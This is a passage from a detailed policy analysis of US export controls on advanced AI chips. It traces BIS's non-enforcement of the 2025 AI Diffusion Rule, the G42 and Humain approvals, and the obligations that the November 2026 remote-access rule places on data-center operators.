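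This was a sensible reading, but it relied on a press release. A promise not to enforce a requirement is not a license, and BIS could still have enforced the requirement against later shipments. A company that had followed the agency's published policy would have had a strong defense, but its lenders and insurers might have preferred a regulation.

In May 2026, GAO decided that Commerce should have submitted the announcement to Congress as a rule. BIS nevertheless reaffirmed its non-enforcement policy 19 days later.

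The policy was hardest to interpret for the parts of the AI Diffusion Rule that gave permission. An agency can decline to enforce a license requirement, but it isn't clear what it means to decline to enforce an exception or an approval program. The Emirati company still needed licenses, so it had reason to want to know whether it could apply for National VEU status. If not, it might have wanted to use the data center program of October 2024, whose text the 2025 rule had replaced. BIS addressed neither possibility in its announcement.

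Morrison Foerster wrote in November 2026 that it had been unclear whether parts of the rule that reinforced earlier BIS guidance were still valid.

### Chinese-owned buyers outside China

The most serious confusion was over sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, where other buyers needed no license. BIS had required a license for these sales since November 2023. In January 2025, it moved this requirement for the strongest chips from its original section into the new worldwide license requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, it was unclear whether selling those chips to Chinese subsidiaries still required a license.

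A year later, on May 31, 2026, BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the 2023 requirement still applied, and that its non-enforcement policy had never covered buyers with a parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country. Baker McKenzie had given essentially the same advice in 2025, so careful exporters had reason to keep applying for licenses throughout.

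The requirement had become stricter when BIS moved it to a new section. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains that, before the move, an exporter violated it only if the exporter knew that the chips were going to a Chinese-owned company. After the move, an exporter could be liable without knowing. BIS was thus enforcing one part of the AI Diffusion Rule as that rule had rewritten it, while refusing to enforce the surrounding text.

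FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favors tight controls on China, blamed the Commerce Department for creating a loophole. It noted that orders from Southeast Asia, where many Chinese companies have subsidiaries, had surged over the previous year. This is weak evidence of how many chips Chinese companies bought, because American and local companies were also building many data centers there. FDD also traced the license requirement to January 2025, but BIS had introduced it in 2023, so the case for a real gap in the law is weaker than FDD suggested.

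A gap in practice is more plausible. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips had reached such companies. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* refers to a report claiming hundreds of thousands. Without sales records, there is no good way to tell whether the number was small or very large. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted in the article, said BIS had also not made clear whether it was enforcing the extra checks that TSMC was supposed to make on orders for AI chips, so a Chinese subsidiary might have been able to order its own chips from TSMC.

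BIS did not try to undo past sales. Data center operators acting in good faith could keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice". Hogan Lovells took this to mean that these operators would not violate General Prohibition 10, which BIS had also used against Huawei's chips. This was lenient toward buyers who should have had a license, but BIS would have struggled to punish them for a misunderstanding it had taken a year to correct.

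### The Gulf agreements and licenses

Where the older controls still required licenses, BIS could set security terms for each buyer. The governments of the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, the most important cases, negotiated directly with Washington. This suited the Trump administration's wider approach, which included a July 2025 order promoting exports of complete American AI packages.

On May 15, 2025, two days after the announcement, President Trump was in Abu Dhabi for the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the finished campus could run about 3.6 million H100s, 11 times as many as a single National VEU could have held in the country in 2027. That month, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to the state-linked company G42, and the rest to American companies building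 there.

American companies got licenses first. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that the Commerce Department had approved chip shipments to its Emirati data centers in September. The approved chips were equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s, which is about 300 million TPP, or 19,000 H100s. Microsoft described the safeguards only in general terms.

The Commerce Department approved chip sales to two Gulf companies, G42 and the Saudi government-backed Humain, on November 19, according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025). Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Business Recorder valued 35,000 of the chips at about $1 billion.

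Nvidia rates a GB300 at about 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 60,000. The total for each company was therefore

35,000 × 60,000 = 2.1 billion TPP

This assumes that the department was counting individual processors, as the price of about $29,000 each suggests. A National VEU could have held only 1.58 billion TPP at the end of 2025, and its ceiling would not have risen above 2.1 billion until the second quarter of 2026. For 16-bit work, however, a GB300 is only about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so 35,000 GB300s equal about 88,000 H100s, a little below the 100,000 allowed under the old schedule.

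Humain's plans far exceeded either figure. On the day of the approval, it announced it intended to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and it was planning a 500-megawatt data center with Elon Musk's xAI. If all 600,000 were GB300s, their combined TPP would be 36 billion, about seven times the 2027 ceiling for a National VEU.

The Commerce Department made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It said BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance. The wording suggests that at least some details were still undecided when the department announced the approvals.

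The department did not publish the requirements. Outsiders therefore don't know whether G42 and Humain had to meet FedRAMP High or a weaker or stronger standard, whether an independent assessor checks the sites, or what the companies must report. The department also did not say whether the companies may rent chips to Chinese customers or store the weights of leading American models, or how quickly BIS could stop deliveries after a breach. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommended in January that the department publish the terms as part of a clear plan for exports to the Gulf.

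That would have helped other operators. A company in Qatar that wanted similar treatment had no list to work from and could not tell an architect what kind of walls to design. Keeping some details secret is reasonable, because a full description of a site's defenses would help an attacker. But naming the standard a building has to meet reveals very little, and BIS had published 19 paragraphs of conditions in January 2025.

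Individual licenses have advantages over a general list. BIS could require more of a 500-megawatt site than of a small one, and withhold later shipments if a company performed badly. License conditions are also binding, unlike the May 2025 guidance. The Gulf terms may be stricter than the VEU conditions, but nobody outside the negotiations can check this.

Security terms for companies in China, meanwhile, were at least partly public. On January 15, 2026, the day the AI Diffusion Rule's site security conditions would have taken effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its new policy on selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. The exporter had to certify that the buyer had shown "sufficient security procedures". According to the law firm Pillsbury, these covered the physical security of the chips and checks to keep unauthorized people from using them remotely.

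The table shows the position in early 2026 for companies without a parent in an arms-embargoed country, apart from the last row.

| Buyer and site | License needed in practice | Published security terms |
|---|---|---|
| Polish company in Poland | No | None |
| American or Malaysian company in Malaysia | No | None |
| G42 in the Emirates, Humain in Saudi Arabia | Yes | "Rigorous" requirements, without details |
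| Chinese company in China, for H200s | Yes | Physical security and screening of remote users |

The lack of terms for Poland makes sense if the main worry is diversion, because few known smuggling routes ran through the country. It makes less sense for Malaysia, which American officials already regarded as a route to China.

### Draft rules that never appeared

The administration had considered restrictions on Malaysia from the start. Bloomberg Law's *Trump to Rescind Global Chip Curbs, Prep New AI Restrictions* reported that officials planned to drop the AI Diffusion Rule and put restrictions on countries that had diverted chips to China, including Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia's trade ministry replied that the technology industry needed clear and consistent policies.

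By July 2025 the Commerce Department had drafted a rule to restrict shipments of AI chips to Malaysia and Thailand, and officials planned to formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule at the same time, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Malay Mail (2025). The draft would have kept strict controls on China and more than 40 other countries, according to The Decoder's *US government plans new AI chip export controls targeting Malaysia and Thailand*. It would have let American companies keep shipping without special authorization for several months.

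A rule for two countries would have been much simpler than the one it was meant to replace, and it would have resolved Poland's and Switzerland's complaints. But smugglers could have moved to Indonesia or Singapore. BIS did not issue the draft, and the old text stayed in the regulations.

The next attempt was far broader. On February 26, 2026, the White House budget office listed a Commerce Department rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" as under review. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported a week later that companies would need American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. The requirements would have grown with the size of the order:

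- for up to 100,000 chips, foreign companies would have needed assurances from their government to the United States, as reported in EMSNow's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*;
- for 200,000 or more, the department considered requiring either investment in American data centers or security guarantees, according to Freifeld (2026), who covered the draft for Reuters.

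This would have ended the division of the European Union, because Germany and Poland would both have needed permission. The new draft was thus stricter than the Biden rule toward close allies, but probably more generous for the largest exports. If the chips were GB300s, 200,000 of them would have a total TPP of 12 billion, more than twice the National VEU ceiling for 2027.

The choice between investment and security was strange. A Saudi investment in a Texas data center might create American jobs and give Saudi Arabia a reason to stay on good terms with Washington, but it would not stop a thief from copying model weights in Riyadh. The 2025 conditions required guards and a yearly assessment regardless of investment.

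The Commerce Department promised on March 5 not to return to the Biden framework, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". People familiar with the new draft told Reuters that it also seemed quite burdensome. On March 13, the budget office's website showed that the department had withdrawn the draft.

The notice gave no reason. An unnamed US official said that the text was "always a draft" and that all the reported discussions were preliminary. A former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration about how to spread American AI while protecting national security. That explanation fits the public record. The department wanted more chips sold abroad with less paperwork, but a worldwide permit system would have required an enormous number of applications, even though it would have given the department leverage over every buyer.

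BIS published no replacement until November 2026. It then returned to the approach of the July 2025 draft, which required licenses for Malaysia and Thailand, and extended the requirement to Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil.

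## What an operator must do under the November 2026 rule

Besides the country licenses, the 2026 remote-access rule, which took effect on November 19, includes requirements that depend on who rents the chips. These apply to data centers anywhere outside the United States. For example, an operator near Warsaw can still buy H100s without a license, but it may now need one to rent them to a Chinese company.

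In 2009 BIS advised that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to export controls, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS still licenses the movement and use of chips, not rental contracts for computing power, but whether a chip needs a license can now depend on the customers it will serve.

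The rule uses "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used "AI". In a footnote, BIS attributes the change to Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". "Advanced SI semiconductors" are the same kinds of chips that BIS already controlled, and the new term doesn't introduce a test of how capable a model is.

### Counting what restricted customers rent

An operator should first work out how much computing power it supplies to restricted customers, meaning companies headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, or with an ultimate parent there. The threshold is 12 million TPP. If a data center will supply more than that, whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips to it needs a license. In H100s, the threshold is

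12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

With newer chips, the number is much smaller: 200 GB300s reach the threshold.

Linked data centers count together toward the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, sites are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents 400 H100s to a Chinese company at a site in Johor, Malaysia, and another 400 at a site in Singapore. Each site is well below the threshold, but together they supply about 12.7 million TPP, so the operator needs a license if it runs them as one system. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing power for restricted customers separate.

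It is less clear whether the operator must add up the computing power its customers rent. BIS's explanation refers to access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies". If two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 500 H100s at one site, neither exceeds the threshold alone, but a cautious operator would count their combined total of 15.8 million TPP.

TPP measures how fast chips can compute, not how long they are used. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for a day is over the threshold, while one that rents 700 for a year is under it, even though the second gets about 250 times as much computing.

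Indirect access counts too, so an operator has to check who will use the chips as well as who signs the contract. If a reseller in Singapore rents 2,000 H100s and passes half of them on to a Chinese developer, the operator is supplying that developer. BIS requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the restricted countries. The license test is narrower and depends only on a customer's headquarters and ultimate parent. A Chinese fund with 20% of a Malaysian customer would not normally be its ultimate parent, but the operator can't judge that without knowing about the stake.

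Suppliers also have to ask about the operator's customers, because they need a license if they have "knowledge" that the chips will serve restricted customers above the threshold. They depend on the operator for this information, so an operator should expect these questions whenever it places a large order.

It is harder to tell whether the rule covers a Chinese company that buys answers from a model rather than time on chips. In 2025 BIS would have let VEUs offer such services freely. Its new rule is aimed at running advanced models as well as training them, and the phrase "direct or indirect access" could be broad enough to include a company that sends millions of questions a day to a model in Malaysia. An operator with such customers has good reason to ask BIS before assuming that the rule doesn't apply to them.

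The requirement still applies when the chips are built into a foreign-made server. Normally, the de minimis provision can exempt a foreign product from US export rules if only a small share of its parts are controlled American ones, but Morrison Foerster notes that BIS made this provision unavailable here. The control also covers related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

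BIS will review license applications case by case. This is better for applicants than a presumption of denial, but without published criteria an operator can't tell a customer how likely approval is.

The threshold is very low compared with what frontier training needs. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 758 H100s would take about ten and a half years to complete 10^26 operations. But the threshold is a better barrier to training than to inference, because a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators without any of them exceeding it. The company would struggle to train one large model on those 7,000 chips, since training needs very fast connections between them. It could run a finished model on them fairly easily, because each question can go to a different site.

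BIS describes the restriction as applying to overseas data centers. A chip that a cloud company buys in the United States for a site in Virginia is not exported, so a Chinese company could apparently still rent thousands of H100s there. That is a smaller risk than the same rental in Malaysia, because American authorities can inspect the site and act against its operator. But the customer still gets the computing power that BIS wants to deny it abroad.

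### The exemption for recommender systems

An operator above the threshold should next find out what its customers do with the chips, because BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses videos for social media users or products for online shoppers. BIS reasoned that these systems "do not pose the same national security threat".

*Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) gives TikTok's local operations and the Singapore company Sea as examples of businesses that could benefit. TikTok is the better example because its owner, ByteDance, is Chinese. Sea has its headquarters in Singapore, so it would not need the exemption unless its ultimate parent were in a restricted country.

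A chip that ranks videos can also train a language model, and a company like ByteDance does both, so an operator that relies on the exemption needs some evidence of what the chips are doing. It could put the recommender system on a separate cluster, restrict other uses in the contract and keep usage logs. A customer's written assurance would be weak protection if the operator had ignored signs of a large training run.

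### Chips for the five countries

The third check is the destination. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a license no matter who the data center's customers are, because BIS judged that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement also applies to transfers within each country. A Malaysian company therefore needs a license to sell its used H100 servers to another Malaysian company.

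The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS also warned that if governments tolerate evasion, it may restrict imports from their countries, add license requirements or lower their status under US export rules. It may also put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List.

Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, don't need the country license, provided that the exporter, reexporter or transferor files reports with BIS. This means the supplier usually has to report, not the operator. The reports are monthly, according to the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). Gayed describes December 1, 2026 as both the start of the first reporting cycle and the first deadline, so a supplier should check which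 it is.

The exclusion reverses the positions of American and local companies. Under the 2025 rule, a Malaysian company could eventually have held far more H100s in Malaysia than the American cloud company that has a million worldwide could. Now the American company can bring in any number, but the Malaysian company needs a license. A German or Japanese company building in Malaysia also needs a license, although the 2025 rule would have let it apply for the same Universal VEU status as an American company.

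BIS's wording may also leave a way around the license requirement. A Malaysian group could set up a subsidiary with a real headquarters in Texas and have it own the chips in Johor. The subsidiary would seem to qualify because its own headquarters is American. A Chinese group could not use the same structure, because BIS separately requires a license when the ultimate parent is in an arms-embargoed country.

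An American company in Malaysia still has to count its restricted customers. If it rents 1,000 H100s there to a Chinese company for anything but a recommender system, it needs a license like any other operator.

For the rest of the world, BIS largely returned to the license requirements it had before the AI Diffusion Rule. The Polish company needs no license to import its chips. The Emirati company needs one unless it is among the parties covered by the separate exception BIS created for the Emirates earlier in 2026.

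BIS also made it harder for chip designers in countries that need a license to show chip factories that their products are not advanced AI chips. A Singapore cloud company could have trouble getting a factory in Taiwan to make a processor it designed, even if it planned to use the chip only in Singapore.

### Chips already in use

The new control also applies to chips that an operator bought lawfully years ago. If the Polish company starts renting 1,000 of its H100s to a Chinese developer in 2027, it will need a license for the new use, even though the chips stay in the same racks. BIS puts this duty on the owner, the operator or any other party making the transfer. The duty applies even to a company that bought the data center later and took no part in the original chip purchase.

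BIS gave existing providers 90 days to obtain a license. A data center that was supplying restricted customers above the threshold before November 19 must have one by February 17, 2027 if it wants to continue, or "face future export restrictions". A pending application may not be enough. Garekar reported that the whole rule would take effect after 90 days, but the other requirements applied immediately. Shipments that were already on their way have a conditional 30-day grace period.

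An operator that continues without a license faces future restrictions. This is an odd penalty, and BIS may have chosen it because its authority is weaker here. If a chip has served the same Chinese customer since 2025, it is hard to identify a new export or transfer that BIS could license. But BIS can still block the operator's next order, which is a serious threat to a business that needs to keep buying newer chips.

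Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of such earlier arrangements "significant but contestable". BIS's own 2009 and 2014 opinions favor the operators. Garekar likewise writes that it was not illegal for data centers in Southeast Asia to supply Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent until the US government acted in November.

Companies can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, four weeks before the deadline for existing providers. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as key subjects for comments. An operator that hopes BIS will raise the threshold can't safely wait for a decision, because the rule already applies.

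### What BIS removed and what it kept

BIS used the same rule to rescind most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster and Gayed together report that it removed:

- the worldwide license requirement for the strongest chips;
- the country groups and limits on computing power;
- the exception for listed allies and the low-volume exception;
- control number 4E091, including its reach over weights trained abroad;
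- the red flag for cloud companies whose foreign customers train controlled models.

BIS kept the manufacturing exception, which should let an eligible factory keep receiving chips without a license for each shipment. The exception matters more now that Malaysia and Thailand are on the license list, because companies there assemble and test chips and servers.

The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips also still applies worldwide. The 2025 wording reproduced by AGORA covers foreign-made items "destined to any location worldwide". An H100 made in Taiwan therefore stays subject to US regulations in Warsaw, even though nobody needs a license to send it there. Without this reach, BIS would have had little basis for telling a Polish company which customers may rent a chip that was never in the United States.

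BIS's summary of the rule includes no new control on model weights. The American developer from the earlier example can now license its closed model to the Malaysian telecom company without a 4E091 export license. Other export rules still apply, including those on blacklisted companies and weapons programs.

### Whether the VEU program survived

It is less certain that BIS removed the whole data center VEU program. Gayed writes that BIS removed the program's "framework" from § 748.15, the section of the regulations that authorizes VEUs, but elsewhere in the newsletter he says only that BIS removed the VEU caps. An investment newsletter is also a weak source for such a detail.

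Universal and National VEU status are very likely gone. BIS lists Part 748, which contained the program and its 19 paragraphs of conditions, among the parts it amended, and states in its summary that it is rescinding the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule. But the summary is broader than what BIS did, because BIS kept the manufacturing exception and the worldwide reach over foreign-made chips.

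BIS may also have undone only its January 2025 rewrite of the program, which would restore the October 2024 version. If BIS instead deleted all the data center provisions, a company in the Emirates or Malaysia would have to rely mainly on ordinary licenses.

The difference could matter because the 2024 program was open to most countries where advanced chips needed a license. If BIS restored it on the same terms, it could now also cover the five newly listed countries. A company planning a large site in one of them should check the current § 748.15 and ask BIS whether it is accepting applications. No existing site is likely to lose its status, since BIS does not appear to have approved any.

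### The two rules compared

| Subject | 2025 AI Diffusion Rule | 2026 remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Buyers of the strongest chips everywhere, with exceptions for allies and small orders | Non-American buyers in five more countries, and foreign data centers anywhere that serve restricted customers on a large scale |
| Limits | Country allocations, VEU ceilings and a yearly allowance for small buyers | 12 million TPP supplied to restricted customers without a license |
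| Site security | FedRAMP High, guards, staff vetting and other conditions for VEUs and for sites storing controlled weights | No general standard announced |
| Model weights | License required for certain closed models | 4E091 removed |
| Remote customers | Restrictions on training controlled models, but inference allowed | License required above the threshold for training or inference, except for recommender systems |
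| Reporting | Chip counts by VEUs, and notices and reports from some sellers | Monthly reports by suppliers to American companies in the five countries |

The 2026 rule is much simpler for most operators. A Polish or Indian company with no restricted customers can buy chips without a vetting process, a national allocation or an American assessor, although India's position depends on the older license lists that BIS restored. An operator with many Chinese customers must do more than under the VEU conditions, which did not prevent it from renting chips to those customers for inference.

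The largest change is in site security. BIS's summary describes customer checks, licenses and reports, but no standard for cybersecurity, buildings, guards or staff.

BIS can still attach security conditions to individual licenses, as it did for G42 and Humain. It could ask a Malaysian company for FedRAMP High, an annual assessment or something stricter before approving a large order. But an American company in Malaysia needs no license to receive chips, so BIS can't set conditions this way unless the company also wants to serve restricted customers above the threshold.

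This is a poor match for the risk of theft. American companies are the most likely to bring the leading American closed models to Malaysia, and under the 2025 rule, sites holding those models' weights would have needed dedicated storage and limits on outgoing data. BIS named "algorithmic theft" among the dangers of letting restricted companies use advanced computing power. But a Chinese intelligence service could still steal a model from a data center in Johor even if Chinese companies cannot rent chips there.

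Large American companies have their own reasons to protect their models, and some may already exceed what BIS asked for in 2025. But the host government, customers and BIS no longer have a common standard to check them against. BIS could have kept the exclusion for American companies and required an outside security assessment only at sites that store leading closed models. That would have spared ordinary data centers most of the expense Oracle complained about.

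### Reactions in Singapore

On November 17, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore could facilitate American checks on how companies there use advanced chips. He added that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but would act against businesses that used the country to get around them (Tham, 2026, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*).

Wong expected the rule to reduce transshipment through Singapore but thought the country could manage that. He was more concerned about chips for local companies and data centers. According to 2025 figures, Nvidia attributed 22% of its global chip revenue to Singapore, but only 1% of the chips were in use there, and most went straight to other countries. The license requirement for Singapore may therefore affect only a small part of the sales recorded there, although long chains of buyers and destinations make false paperwork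 harder to spot.

The two governments agreed the same day to work on practical arrangements for Singapore users to keep "trusted access" to American technology. The agreement could eventually help local companies get licenses, but it doesn't exempt them from the license requirement.

BIS may not be able to answer its new questions through inspections alone. In June 2025, BIS officials visited Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, and checked its goods, documents and compliance with the rules on use. In November 2026, Garekar reported that US and Singaporean authorities were still examining the company's activities. Tracing the owners of every large customer takes longer than matching serial numbers to chips, and BIS has few officers abroad to do it.

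Garekar described the result for Singapore as a two-tier system, with strict licensing for local and other non-American operators and exemptions for companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. She warned that the crackdown could end Southeast Asia's data center boom. That seems too pessimistic for American-owned sites, which can keep receiving chips. Local operators that borrowed to build for Chinese tenants are in greater danger, since they now need licenses both to buy more chips and to keep their largest customers.

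### Investors and Congress

Gayed welcomed the rule as one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy and said it favored American companies over foreign competitors. He is right about the advantage for American companies, but whether the rule is deregulatory depends on the starting point. BIS removed a great deal from the text of the AI Diffusion Rule, but it had never enforced that text. In practice, a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could still buy H100s without a license on November 18, but needed one from November 19.

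John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the rule "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said it would help protect America's lead in AI. He praised it for closing off remote access but did not mention the security of the data centers themselves.

BIS normally writes export rules itself, but according to its announcement, this rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Morrison Foerster noted that the rule came amid predictions of intense congressional oversight of how the administration was handling chip diversion.
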